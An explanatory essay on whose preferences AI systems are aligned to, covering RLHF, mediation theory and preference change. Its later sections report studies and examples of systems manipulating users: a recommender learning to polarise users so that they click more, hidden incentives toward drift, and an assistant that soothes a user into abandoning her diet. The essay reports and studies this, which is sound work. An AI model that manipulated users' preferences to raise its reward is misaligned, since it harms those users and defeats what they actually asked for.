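# AI that changes the preferences it serves, and whether there is a separate human to align it to

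## Whose preferences an AI system is aligned to

AI alignment aims to make artificial intelligence systems act in line with what people want or value. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) traces the concern behind it to Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who warned in 1960 that anyone who gives a purpose to a machine they cannot easily interrupt should first make sure it is the right purpose. Wiener assumed that the purpose exists before the machine starts. Most technical work on alignment since then has made the same assumption and concentrated on conveying the purpose to the machine accurately.

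### Principals, preferences and values

An AI system's principal is the person or group it acts for. The term comes from economics, where a principal engages an agent to act for them, and AI companies now use it in their own rules. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, defines principals as those whose instructions the model should heed and on whose behalf it should act. The three kinds are Anthropic, the businesses that build products on the model, and the users. The model should also care about the wellbeing of people who are not its principals, such as the other speaker in a conversation it translates for a user. Most technical work considers a simpler case, with one person and one agent.

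What a principal wants can mean several things, including their preferences and their values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation. Saying that a person prefers X to Y doesn't mean that X is better in some impersonal sense. "Value" is a broader term. Philosophers generally use it for what ought to be promoted in the world, such as justice or well-being, while Gabriel and Ghazavi also cite a looser definition from technology design, roughly whatever is important to people in their lives. Someone who values honesty may still prefer to be told that their haircut looks fine, even if it doesn't.

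In *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, Li (2026) distinguishes revealed preferences, which show up in what people choose, from ideal preferences, which they would have if they were rational and well informed. Anthropic wants its models to consider a user's immediate desires, final goals and long-term flourishing, and leaves it to the model's judgment how to balance them. It considers dependence on the model acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. This test works only if the person's endorsement is not itself a product of the dependence.

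### Reward functions and Markov decision processes

Training an AI system to serve any of these wants usually requires expressing them in numbers. A reward function gives each step the system takes a number that stands in for how much the principal wants that step. In reinforcement learning, the system tries actions and adjusts its behavior towards those that earn more reward.

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states $\mathcal{S}$ (the ways the world can be), a set of actions $\mathcal{A}$, a transition function $\mathcal{T}$ that gives the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward function $R$. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward over some number of steps $H$:

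$$\langle \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, R \rangle, \qquad \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right]$$

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates the parts of a reinforcement learning problem with a thermostat. The state is the room's temperature, and the actions are turning the heater on or off. The transitions are how the room physically warms with the heater on and cools with it off. The reward is 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. After enough trial and error, the system learns to turn the heater on when the room is cold.

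That list doesn't include the person who wants 70°F. $R$ encodes their preference, which is fixed before the process begins, and no heater setting changes it. If a winter at 66°F left them perfectly comfortable at that temperature, the model could not represent the change.

### Inferring wants from choices and ratings

Nobody can write a rule like the thermostat's for a good conversation. Reward learning instead infers the reward function from what people do, an idea with roots in the economic theory of revealed preference. In the simplest version of that theory, if a person picks X from options that include Y, X counts as at least as good as Y for that person.

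Inferring preferences from choices can easily go wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dinner guest who declines an apple when it is the last fruit in the basket but takes it when there is also an orange. Her choices alone suggest that she prefers no fruit to an apple in the first case and an apple to no fruit in the second. She declined the last apple out of politeness, which a record of her choices doesn't show.

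Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous with ChatGPT, applies the same idea to language models. Lambert describes three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then ask people to pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. Finally, they train the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the standard early recipe, used about 10,000 examples for the first step, 33,000 prompts for the second and 31,000 for the third.

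The usual link between picks and scores is the Bradley–Terry model. If $r(y)$ is the score of answer $y$, the probability that a person picks answer $y_w$ over answer $y_l$ is

$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\big(r(y_w) - r(y_l)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a 50% chance. A gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the picks that people really made come out as probable as possible. Only the gaps matter, so adding ten to every score changes nothing.

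*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies the formula as a binary logit, a standard model of consumer choice in economics, and points out that it assumes a latent utility, a hidden quantity that the choices reflect. On this assumption, the utility exists before the rater compares anything, and hesitation or inconsistency is noise around it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, more cautiously describes comparisons as judgments that people make under instructions and time pressure, and notes that a rater may reward a confident answer even when it is wrong.

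As Lambert explains, the standard version of RLHF also simplifies the MDP by removing state transitions. A prompt comes from a dataset, the model answers, and the episode ends. This formulation therefore leaves out any effect an answer has on the person who reads it. RLHF is now one of several stages of training, and for tasks such as math problems, developers often reward answers that a program can check. They still rely heavily on human preferences for tone, style and other qualities that no program can verify.

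### What a recommender system optimizes

Recommender systems select the videos, posts or products people see on large platforms, using weaker evidence of what people prefer than a rater's considered choice. *Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual design, in which one program retrieves candidates from a catalogue that may hold hundreds of millions of items and another scores and ranks them. On most social media, according to *Recommended Selves* (2026), the ranking is essentially based on how similar users engaged with similar posts.

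The score often comes from what engineers call a value model, which is a weighted sum of predictions, such as whether the viewer will like a post and how long they will spend on it. It has little to do with values in the philosophical sense. *Baseline and Incremental* (2026), a paper on Instagram's feed, reports that the predicted chance of a like has a rank correlation of 0.69 with how often the viewer has liked posts in the past, so much of the prediction reflects the viewer's habits rather than the post.

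Some platforms train the recommender by reinforcement learning. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) explains that the reward for each step is generally engagement, such as a click. The system maximizes the total reward over time. Clicks are used because behavior roughly indicates what people want, need or value. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) calls this evidence useful but imperfect, since clicks and views disproportionately reflect fast, reactive behavior.

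### The fixed-preference assumption

The designs of the thermostat, the chatbot and the feed rest on the same assumption about the principal, which Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, describe as the implicit belief that preferences are "stable, well-defined, and external to the system". Preferences could be external to the system without being stable. If they changed only with age, for example, developers would just have to keep measuring them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) distinguishes two current practices. Some developers fix a set of values as the target once, while others personalize, taking as the target whatever preferences the system currently infers. Personalization can keep up with a user who changes, but it accepts each newly inferred preference regardless of what caused it.

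Assuming that preferences are fixed gives the optimization a definite target, and for many tasks it does no harm. Someone who asks for a bug fix generally wants the same thing at the end of the job as at the start. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker defended the assumption in 1977, arguing that addiction, habit, fashion and the effects of marketing are all compatible with stable preferences, because changes in prices, incomes and information can explain the behavior. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists largely stopped discussing preference change as a result.

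There is considerable evidence that people's preferences are not fixed. Appetites vary with blood sugar and hormones, and self-restraint makes little sense unless a person's motives can change. Kanwal and Tran collect findings from psychology that are more directly relevant to reward learning. After a choice, people often come to value the chosen option more, especially if their initial preference was weak. They favor a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent mortality rate. Their expressed preferences can also depend on whether an experimenter asks them to choose, rate or price the options. If asking people about their preferences helps form those preferences, then asking a rater to compare options slightly changes what the comparison is meant to measure.

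*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, August 2026) reviews how far alignment research has taken its idea of value from economics. The researchers started from four highly cited papers, three of them about training on human preferences or feedback, and gathered 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite the four. They kept 94 after discarding those that mention value alignment only in passing. Two annotators read each paper and answered thirteen questions about it, such as whether it defines value and whether it treats values as measurable.

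Of the 94 papers, 79% neither define nor describe values, and 82% use preferences in place of values. About 87% use utility maximization, which models a person as choosing whatever scores highest on a single scale, and 91% don't specify a group of people whose values the AI should follow. Smart and colleagues conclude that the field has mostly adopted the economist's view of the person, including the belief that values are individual and static, without defending it.

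The review sampled papers that cite the classics of preference training, so its results naturally lean towards preferences. The reviewers say that the 87% is unsurprising, because utility maximization is inherent in RLHF. The figure most relevant to fixed preferences, the 53% of papers counted as treating values as static, is the weakest. It includes papers that merely leave change unexplained, and annotators agreed on this question only 51% of the time, hardly better than chance. The review gives average agreement as around 85%, but the fifteen items in its table average about 70%. Agreement was at least 84% on whether a paper uses preferences or principles and on whether it maximizes utility. Given these numbers, I would be wary of saying that alignment researchers believe preferences are fixed.

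 Many of them may simply never have raised the matter.

Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests she makes for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget all that and order fast food. The assistant can either hold her to her first instruction or respect what she wants now.

A defender of fixed preferences could reply that Alice may have wanted both health and burgers all along, and that only the balance between them shifted that evening. Kanwal and Tran themselves describe preferences as layered, with passing wants on top of longer commitments that may conflict with them. But the assistant still needs one reward function, and Alice's requests don't determine which. A reward function that captures the first conversation favors refusing the burger, and one that captures the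 second favors ordering it.

The reply fails in the next part of the example. Suppose the developers trained the assistant to maximize Alice's future satisfaction, and in training, soothing her worries about her health satisfied her more than continually encouraging her to eat well. The best policy for that objective is then to ignore her original request and support her unhealthy routine. Alice ends up sincerely satisfied and endorses both the result and the assistant's influence on her, though the Alice who made the request might be horrified at the result.

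More accurate measurement would not help, because the later Alice's ratings are already accurate. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), a study of how people's moral judgments shift over time, suggests separating legitimate changes of preference from illegitimate ones, and counts as legitimate the changes of people who work out what they think as they decide. Telling the two apart, it argues, requires understanding the mechanism behind the change, and in Alice's case that mechanism is the assistant.

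Carroll and colleagues respond with a new decision model, the Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process (DR-MDP), in which the reward function can change and the AI can change it. Mediation theorists, who belong to a school in the philosophy of technology, argue that even before AI changes anyone's preferences, there was never a purely human Alice to consult, because human values form jointly with technologies. They call this the hybridity thesis. On either account, Wiener's purpose is no longer independent of the machine, and it is unclear whom a system is aligned to if it helps form the preferences it serves.

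## What mediation theory says about the person being served

The hybridity thesis comes from postphenomenology, a branch of the philosophy of technology founded by the American philosopher Don Ihde. The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek developed it into mediation theory, which studies how technologies help shape how people perceive, act and judge. Both philosophers started from phenomenology, the study of experience from the first-person point of view. Phenomenologists hold that experience is always of something, so a person who sees always sees a tree, a face or some other thing. They call this directedness intentionality, although in ordinary English the word suggests doing things on purpose.

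Ihde added that the directedness usually passes through a device. Verbeek (2008), in *Obstetric Ultrasound and the Technological Mediation of Morality*, gives the example of radio telescopes, which pick up radiation that no eye can see. Astronomers have only the image the telescope produces from the radiation, with no unaided view to compare it with. Verbeek applies the same idea to the people looking as well as to the things they look at.

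### Ihde's relations and Verbeek's additions

In *Technology and the Lifeworld* (1990), Ihde described four relations between people, technologies and the world. Verbeek later added three for devices that merge with the body, respond to the person or add a layer to what the person sees. The table below gives a schema for each relation, with arrows showing the direction of attention. The first four rows come from *What can we learn from Don Ihde?* and the rest from *Verbeek’s theory of technological mediation*, both FutureLearn course texts from the University of Twente, where Verbeek was a professor.

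| Relation | Schema | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embodiment | (human – technology) → world | The person perceives through the device | Microscope, phone call |
| Hermeneutic | human → (technology – world) | The person reads the device's picture of the world | Brain scan, metal detector |
| Alterity | human → technology (world) | The person deals with the device itself | Cash machine, robot |
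| Background | human (technology / world) | The device shapes the surroundings | Heating, air conditioning |
| Fusion (cyborg) | (human / technology) → world | The device merges with the body | Cochlear implant, pacemaker |
| Immersion | human ↔ technology / world | The surroundings register the person and respond | Hospital bed that detects a fall |
| Augmentation | (human – technology) → world → (technology – world) | The device adds a second layer of information | Smart glasses |

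An AI system can have several of these relations with a person at once. A chatbot's users talk to it, which is an alterity relation, and they also read its summaries of the news, which is a hermeneutic one. A recommender system is closest to immersion, because it tracks what people watch and changes what it shows them in response.

The relations by themselves are compatible with a separate principal. Someone can want to see Saturn, buy a telescope for that purpose and look through it. Ihde thought humans could be imagined living without any technology in a stable, protected garden, although no known people ever has. Pavanini (2024), in *Postphenomenology and Human Constitutive Technicity*, identifies this as the
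point on which Ihde and Verbeek differ. Ihde makes a claim about history and method, that people have always lived with technologies and researchers should study them accordingly. Verbeek makes a claim about what exists. In *What Things Do* (2005), he argued that who a person is, and what the world is for them, take shape within the relation to a technology rather than being complete before it.

*Cyborg intentionality* (Verbeek, 2008) distinguishes three blends of human and technological directedness. In mediated intentionality, a person's directedness passes through a device. In composite intentionality, the device has a directedness of its own, which adds to the person's. In hybrid intentionality, the technology merges with the person, as a neural implant does, so nobody can clearly tell the human part of the result from the technological part.

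Verbeek uses "hybrid" more broadly in *Moralizing Technology* (2011). Selinger introduces a symposium on the book in *Confronting the Moral Dimensions of Technology Through Mediation Theory*, and the symposium's contributors quote passages in which Verbeek finds hybrid intentionality even in the use of binoculars, thermometers and air conditioners. In the narrow sense, hardly any user of a chatbot or a feed is part of a hybrid, because neither merges with anyone's body. The hybridity thesis applies to these users only in the broad sense, which also covers the owner of a thermostat.

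### The ultrasound scan

Verbeek's main example of a technology that shapes its users' morality is the ultrasound scan in pregnancy. When he wrote, Dutch clinics offered every pregnant couple two scans. The first, between weeks 10 and 12, dates the pregnancy and measures the thickness of the fold at the back of the fetus's neck. Doctors use this measurement, usually together with a blood test, to calculate the risk of Down's syndrome. The second, at week 20, checks the whole body for defects. Dutch law allowed abortion, under certain conditions, until week 24.

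Verbeek argues that an ultrasound scan does more than show parents what was already there. An 11-week-old fetus measures about 8.5 cm and weighs 30 grams, but on the screen it looks as big as a newborn. It also seems to float in space, cut off from its mother's body. Parents can learn its sex and give it a name, and they often put the printout in the baby album. All this encourages people to treat the fetus as a person.

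The scan also makes the fetus a patient. Software measures its body, and doctors describe it in terms of medical variables and disease risks. Birth defects become a preventable form of suffering.

The scan also changes the parents. Once they can learn of a defect in time to end the pregnancy, they have to decide whether they want to know and, if there is a defect, whether to continue. Declining the scan is also a choice, and a conspicuous one in a society that considers scanning responsible. Even a couple who want only the due date will find it hard not to search the practitioner's face for a hint about the neck fold. In Verbeek's words, the scan "constitutes expecting parents as decision-makers", a role many of them never asked for. He writes partly from experience, and the online journal Public Discourse quotes his recollection that a scan "reorganized the relations between our unborn child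 and ourselves".

The scan leaves the parents' decision open, since the picture can strengthen their attachment and discourage abortion, while the diagnosis can encourage it. Certainty about Down's syndrome requires amniocentesis, which carries a miscarriage risk of about 1 in 250. Verbeek writes that this is often higher than the risk that the child has the syndrome, and he infers that many parents care more about excluding Down's than about losing a healthy child. He also reports that the 20-week scan appears to have increased abortions for milder defects such as a harelip, but he cites only a Dutch newspaper. The example is more useful for understanding the position the scan puts parents in than as evidence of how it changes their choices.

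### Three claims about influence

The ultrasound example can illustrate three claims about technology and values, which differ a good deal in strength.

The weakest claim is the causal one, that technologies cause people's preferences to change. A couple who meant to end a pregnancy may change their minds after seeing an ultrasound image. On this claim, the scanner is separate from the couple and alters what they want. Hardly anyone disputes this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews work on dark patterns (such as interface designs that steer people into unwanted subscriptions), microtargeted advertising and recommender systems. The philosophers it covers mostly take the influence for granted, but disagree about when it counts as manipulation and whether technologies have created new kinds of manipulation.

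Verbeek's stronger claim is that technologies shape what people count as a reason. Before anyone could measure it, the thickness of a fetus's neck fold was no reason to do anything. Verbeek writes that technologies largely determine "what can be recognized as a moral obligation". He borrows another example from the Dutch philosopher Gerard de Vries. Critics once condemned anesthesia on moral and theological grounds, but today it would be immoral to operate without it.

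The constitutive claim is the strongest form of the hybridity thesis, which holds that there is no person with values prior to any technology. Constitution differs from causation. A heater causes a room to be warm, but one can describe the heater without mentioning the room. Being a goalkeeper partly consists in playing under the rules of soccer, so nobody can explain what a goalkeeper is without mentioning the game. Similarly, prenatal testing partly constitutes the deciding parent, because without it a couple expecting a child would have no decision of this kind to make.

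But a goalkeeper is also a person who existed before joining the team. The ultrasound example shows that a technology can constitute a role, which is much less than a whole person with all their values. Verbeek's own text contains evidence against the larger claim. He allows that parents may refuse the scan because they believe that unborn life may not be terminated, and he describes such people as guided by norms that "exist separately from the situation in which they need to be applied". That norm is much older than the scanner. A mediation theorist could answer that earlier technologies, such as writing, helped form it. Perhaps they did, but that is a claim about technology as a whole rather than about the scanner.

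### From the thesis to the principal

Verbeek writes about parents and their doctors, and doesn't discuss principals. To conclude from his thesis that an AI system has no separable principal, meaning a principal whom one can specify independently of the system, takes an argument with about five premises:

1. What a person values depends on how things appear to them and on what they count as a reason.
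2. Technologies help determine how things appear and what counts as a reason.
3. The dependence is constitutive: subtract the technologies, and no set of values remains.
4. The AI system that serves the person is one of the technologies on which their values depend in this way.
5. If a person's values depend on a system in this way, nobody can specify the person independently of it.

The causal claim gives some support to the second premise, since one way to change what people want is to change how it looks to them. The reasons claim directly supports the first two premises, and the ultrasound scan is good evidence for both. Neither claim establishes the third premise, which needs the constitutive claim. A person might revise their reasons many times under the influence of successive devices and still have, at every moment, a set of values for the next device to work on.

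Even then the argument has a gap, because the third premise is about technologies in general and the fourth is about a single system. Suppose Alice had installed her AI assistant the same morning she asked it to help her eat better. Bathroom scales, food labels and blood tests had probably all helped to form her wish, but the assistant had not. Even if technology had shaped all her values, her assistant might have shaped none of them, and a principal has to be separable only from the system that serves them.

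So whether the fourth premise is true depends on the person and the system. It is false for a new user. It is more plausible for someone who has consulted an assistant every day since childhood, but even then, most evidence would support only the causal claim that the assistant had changed what they want.

The fifth premise looks like a definition, but people can mean at least three things by specifying someone independently of a system.

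### Description, baseline and authority

A principal is separable in description if one can write down their wants separately from the system's state and actions. They are separable in baseline if there is a fact about what they would want had the system not acted on them, or at least a usable estimate of it. They are separable in authority if some standpoint that the system did not produce settles which of their wants should count. Any formal model of a person and an AI system should be tested for all three, since it can keep one kind of separability and lose another.

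The hybridity thesis is almost fully compatible with describing people and technologies separately. A researcher could record the scanner's settings in one column and the parents' wishes in another, even if the scan had helped to form every one of those wishes. Verbeek seems to agree, as he calls humans and things "distinct, but never separated" in his reply to the critics in the symposium that Selinger introduced.

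The difficult case is fusion, such as a brain implant that lifts someone's mood. If the better mood changes what they want, it is unclear whether the implant's setting is part of the device or part of the person's state of mind. Feeds and chatbots don't raise this problem, and a formal model can represent the user's cognitive state as a separate variable.

The constitutive claim raises more problems for the baseline, which the causal claim needs. Saying that a feed changed a viewer's taste means comparing that taste with what it would otherwise have been. The constitutive claim rules out a comparison with a person whom no technology has ever touched. It still allows a more useful comparison with the same person, who has all their other technologies but not this system. A researcher could try to estimate that difference for ultrasound by comparing similar couples in places with and without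 routine scans.

The reasons claim is a bigger problem than the constitutive claim for the idea that there is a separate human to align to. For many couples, there is no answer to what they would have wanted to do about a raised risk of Down's syndrome if nobody could have measured it, because the scan introduced the thing they now have a view about. In a world without scans, they would still have some version of their wish for a healthy child, but not of their wish for a second test after a worrying first one.

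Doing nothing can also influence a person. Parents who decline a scan may blame themselves later because they could have had one. Likewise, an AI assistant that holds back its advice may leave its user in a different position from someone who never had an assistant. An estimate that assumes inaction has no influence would leave out this effect.

The thesis matters most for the question of whose judgment should have authority. Verbeek remarks that the early critics of anesthesia would probably see today's practice as the result of a slippery slope. Most people now would say the critics were wrong. Each side judges by standards that the technology of its time helped to form, and mediation theory supplies no purely human standard for deciding between them. The same difficulty arises when users are asked whether they endorse an AI system's influence, as Alice sincerely did after her assistant's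 soothing led her to give up her diet, if the system has shaped what they count as a reason.

Still, some standpoints for judging the matter are independent of her assistant, including her original request, her doctor's opinion and her sister's. But independence doesn't show that any of them should settle which of her wants count, since earlier selves and doctors can be mistaken. Someone who believed in a purely human core of values could say that Alice's first request should count because it was more truly her own. The hybridity thesis rules out that justification, so anyone who favors the first request needs another. Verbeek looks for one in how people relate to the technologies that shape them, which he regards as a kind of freedom.

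### Objections to the thesis

Several critics think Verbeek infers too much from the fact that people and technologies shape each other. In the same symposium, the philosopher Ibo van de Poel accuses him of the fallacy of division, which is to assume that the parts of a whole share its properties. A person can think, but it doesn't follow that their leg can. Van de Poel argues that, likewise, it doesn't follow that an artifact has intentionality because the artifact and its user have it together. The argument about principals can go wrong in the same way. Even if a user and an assistant form a hybrid with partly technological aims, the user may still have aims of their own.

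In *Verbeek on the Moral Agency of Artifacts*, Arzroomchilar and Novotný (2018) object that the conditions for an event are not parts of the event. Binoculars affect how a person sees a landscape, but only the person is looking at it. If the critics are right, mediation theorists have mistaken what makes a judgment possible for part of the judge. But their example favors their case, because a person can still see the landscape without binoculars, whereas expecting parents cannot see the neck fold unaided.

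Verbeek tells his symposium critics that he rejects the radical separation of humans and things but keeps the distinction between them. This makes his position more believable but weaker. If people remain distinct from their technologies, examples of mutual shaping aren't enough to show that no values would remain without the technologies. Without that distinction, he faces Arzroomchilar and Novotný's complaint that his theory gives him no way to tell the human contribution from the artifact's, even where he wants to.

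Pavanini makes the opposite criticism, that postphenomenologists don't take their own thesis far enough. In *Cyborg intentionality*, Verbeek wrote that intentionality used to belong to "the realm of the exclusively human" and that technology has now entered it. This implies that something purely human existed until implants and psychiatric drugs arrived, which the hybridity thesis denies. Pavanini also asks how a modern antidepressant differs in this respect from a traditional medicinal infusion, or an implant from a denture. Verbeek's answer is that the newer technologies physically alter the person, but so do the older ones. Ihde's imaginary garden has a similar problem. Its inhabitants eat fish and nuts, and Ihde doesn't explain how they catch the fish or crack the nuts without tools.

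Pavanini's remedy is a stronger thesis, drawn from the philosophers Bernard Stiegler and Peter Sloterdijk: technology made humans what they are in the course of evolution. The earliest secure evidence of toolmaking, from Kenya, is about 3.3 million years old, some half a million years older than the genus *Homo*. Once a group depended on stone tools, individuals who made them well were more likely to survive and reproduce, so the tools helped shape the bodies and minds of later generations. On this account, human nature never existed apart from technology.

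This removes the inconsistency and gives the constitutive claim better evidence than the ultrasound scan does, but it also makes the claim less relevant to the question of principals. Evidence that human ancestors evolved with stone tools supports the premise about technologies in general. It doesn't support the premise about a single AI system, because it has no bearing on whether a recommender system gave a particular viewer a taste for a particular kind of video.

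The idea that human life is entangled with technology is also much older than mediation theory, and its proponents drew very different conclusions from it. The German philosopher Ernst Kapp argued in 1877 that tools are projections of human organs, with the hammer modeled on the fist and the telegraph on the nerves, and that people then came to understand their own bodies as mechanisms. Karl Marx thought that material conditions shape consciousness. Both were broadly optimistic about technical progress. In the 20th century, Jacques Ellul and Martin Heidegger also thought that technology shapes all of human life, but this alarmed them. Ellul believed that technology had become autonomous at the expense of human autonomy, and Heidegger believed that it led people to see the world as a stock of resources.

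Verbeek grants that thinkers like Heidegger saw how close the relations between humans and technologies can be, but he thinks they were wrong to treat technology as a threat that ethics should keep away from the human. His claim that people and technologies constitute each other is stronger than the idea that one dominates the other. But someone with Ellul's temperament could accept all of this and consider it a disaster. Likewise, two people could agree that Alice's assistant formed her present wants, and that there is no purely human Alice behind them, and still disagree about whether the assistant had harmed her.

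Martin Peterson, another contributor to the symposium, objects that mountains do everything Verbeek requires of technologies. Climbing the Matterhorn also shapes new experiences, so if that is enough for hybrid intentionality, a climber and a mountain have it too. Verbeek answers that Peterson looks for the moral significance of technologies only in the human intentions behind them. He argues that this is too narrow, because ultrasound changed abortion practice even though nobody developed it to do so. This is a good reason to take unintended effects seriously, but it doesn't explain how an ultrasound scanner differs from a mountain.

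Peterson's objection, applied to principals, suggests that the thesis covers far more than technology. Parents, languages and landscapes also form people's values, and a lawyer can still serve a client whose values come from a childhood in the Alps. If outside influence on a person's values made it impossible to act on their behalf, nobody could act for anyone. The special difficulty with AI must be the narrower one that developers can train a system to earn reward by satisfying wants it helped to create, whereas a mountain gains nothing from what a climber comes to want.

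## Why a recommender system can gain by changing what its users want

A recommender system can get more clicks by becoming better at finding what its users already like, or by making recommendations that shift their tastes toward things that are easier to supply. Developers usually intend only the first, but a click counts the same in both cases.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell brought the second possibility to a wide audience in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He argued that the way for an algorithm to maximize clicks is "to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than simply to show people things they like to click on. He thought that people with extreme political views click more predictably, and he counted the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

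In a later essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell calls this perhaps the clearest example of why people should shape technologies instead of letting technologies shape them, a principle he takes from the Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism. A mediation theorist would say that people can't stop technologies from shaping them. But Russell's argument about clicks requires only that technologies change what people want and that an objective rewards the change, so it doesn't depend on the principle.

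### How the gain arises

Four conditions are enough for a recommender system to gain by changing what its users want. What people see must affect what they later want. Some tastes must bring in more engagement than others. The system's objective must count later engagement as well as the next click, and the system must try enough different sequences of recommendations in training to find which do best. On the second condition, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, suggest that more content may exist for some tastes, and that strong tastes may lead to more engagement than mild ones.

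Suppose a viewer clicks on 30% of the gardening videos in their feed and 10% of the videos about celebrity feuds, but would click on 50% of feud videos after seeing 20 of them. Over 100 recommendations, showing only gardening videos brings 30 clicks on average. Showing only feud videos brings 2 clicks from the first 20 and 40 from the next 80, for a total of 42. A system that maximized expected clicks on only the next recommendation would never show the feud videos, because each of the first 20 brings 0.2 fewer clicks on average than a gardening video. A system trained to maximize total clicks could learn to show them by trial and error, without representing the viewer's tastes and without its developers wanting to change them.

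The predictability that Russell emphasizes is useful to the system only if it helps the system choose what to show. A viewer who never clicked on anything would be perfectly predictable but would bring no reward.

A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum quoted Russell's passage in 2021 and asked for evidence. The contributor accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave this way, but doubted that any existing one did, because changing people is hard. The gain might be too small to distinguish from noise, or tiny compared with the gain from serving people's present tastes better. The contributor also distinguished changed tastes from new information. Someone who discovers a channel through the feed and then watches all its videos may still have the same tastes as before.

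### Short-sighted systems

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, showed how rewarding a system only for the next click, and not for later engagement, can fail to stop it from changing what users want. Auto-induced distributional shift is their term for a change that an algorithm causes in its own input data. A news site's recommender, for example, can change who visits or what each visitor likes. Such a shift isn't always bad, since a collision alarm that works also changes its data by preventing collisions.

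Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if it exists but the learning algorithm would not discover it. They tested for hidden incentives with a game that a program plays against its own past. At each step, the program cooperates or defects. Cooperating subtracts half a point now and adds a full point at the next step, so a program that always cooperates averages 0 points per step and one that always defects averages −½. The researchers set the program to maximize only its present reward, so it should defect. Defecting counts as passing the test because it means the program isn't exploiting its influence on the future.

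Programs with ordinary training almost always passed. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a program at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the programs often failed by cooperating. The reward had not changed, and each copy still learned only from its present reward. But copies that had cooperated a step earlier tended to have higher scores when scores were compared, so they were copied more often. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, also failed in 10 of 30 runs without a population, though only from a specially chosen starting point.

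The researchers then built a toy news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, a small neural network predicts which article they will click, and the site puts an article at the top of the page. Two things then change:

$$g \leftarrow g + 0.03\,w, \qquad w \leftarrow w + 0.003$$

Here $w$ is that type of user's interest in the top article, and $g$ is the type's loyalty, which determines how often such users come back. The simulation then rescales the interests, so that when interest in one topic rises, interest in the others falls. Users therefore return more often if the site suits them, and they come to like whatever it puts at the top.

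The network's score was the accuracy of its predictions. Population-based training raised accuracy faster than ordinary training, but it also made users' interests drift sooner and further. After a few hundred steps, the site typically had only one type of user left. Krueger and colleagues wrote drift into the simulation, and it also occurred under ordinary training, so only the additional drift can be attributed to population-based training. This additional drift appeared only in networks that were more than 60% accurate. Below that level, population-based training caused less drift than ordinary training did.

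As a remedy, the researchers moved the programs between separate copies of the environment, so that no program stayed to benefit from the changes it had caused. This mostly worked in the game but did not noticeably reduce the drift on the news site.

### Profiling, polarizing and satisfying

The network on the toy news site only predicted clicks. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) studied a recommender trained with reinforcement learning to collect as many clicks as possible over a whole session. They use "user tampering" to mean manipulating a user's opinions through recommendations as part of a policy for maximizing long-term engagement.

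Kasirzadeh and Evans first analyze how a recommendation can lead to later reward. The recommendation can produce a click, which the system adds to its record of the user and uses to improve its next choice. It can also change the user's interests, which the system doesn't observe but which affect how the user responds from then on. To show that the record and the interests are distinct, they imagine two students who click on the same three articles about student politics. One cares about politics, and the other has friends in the cover photos. The system has identical records for both, but the first student is more likely to click on an article about national politics.

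In their terms, a system exploits user tampering if it would have learned a different policy in a world where recommendations had no effect on anyone's interests. Because this definition compares two policies, it doesn't require anyone to know what the user would otherwise have wanted, but applying it to a real platform would still require a model of that other world. They also distinguish user tampering from reward tampering, in which a system interferes with its own reward function. Here the reward stays at one point per click, and the system changes the user's interests.

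In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, the recommender makes 30 recommendations per session, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The simulation represents each user as three click probabilities, one for each type of source. The "strong left" user starts at 0.4 for left-wing sources and 0.1 for each of the others. Whenever a left-wing user sees right-wing content, their probability of clicking on left-wing content rises by a random factor, up to a limit of 0.75, and the reverse happens for right-wing users. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on research in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarization.

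Showing the strong left user a right-wing article loses the recommender 0.3 clicks on average. If the article raised the user's taste for left-wing content by a tenth, from 0.4 to 0.44, the recommender would recover the loss after eight more left-wing articles. It would therefore gain clicks overall by showing the right-wing article early in a session, but not near the end.

Q-learning found a policy with three phases. For about the first quarter of the session, the recommender tried out centrist and left-wing content on left-wing users, which revealed their leanings. In the second quarter it showed them mostly right-wing content, despite the low chance of a click, and in the second half mostly left-wing content. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It showed the centrist user, whom the polarization rule doesn't affect, content that matched their existing taste. The same three phases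 appeared with four users who weren't in its training.

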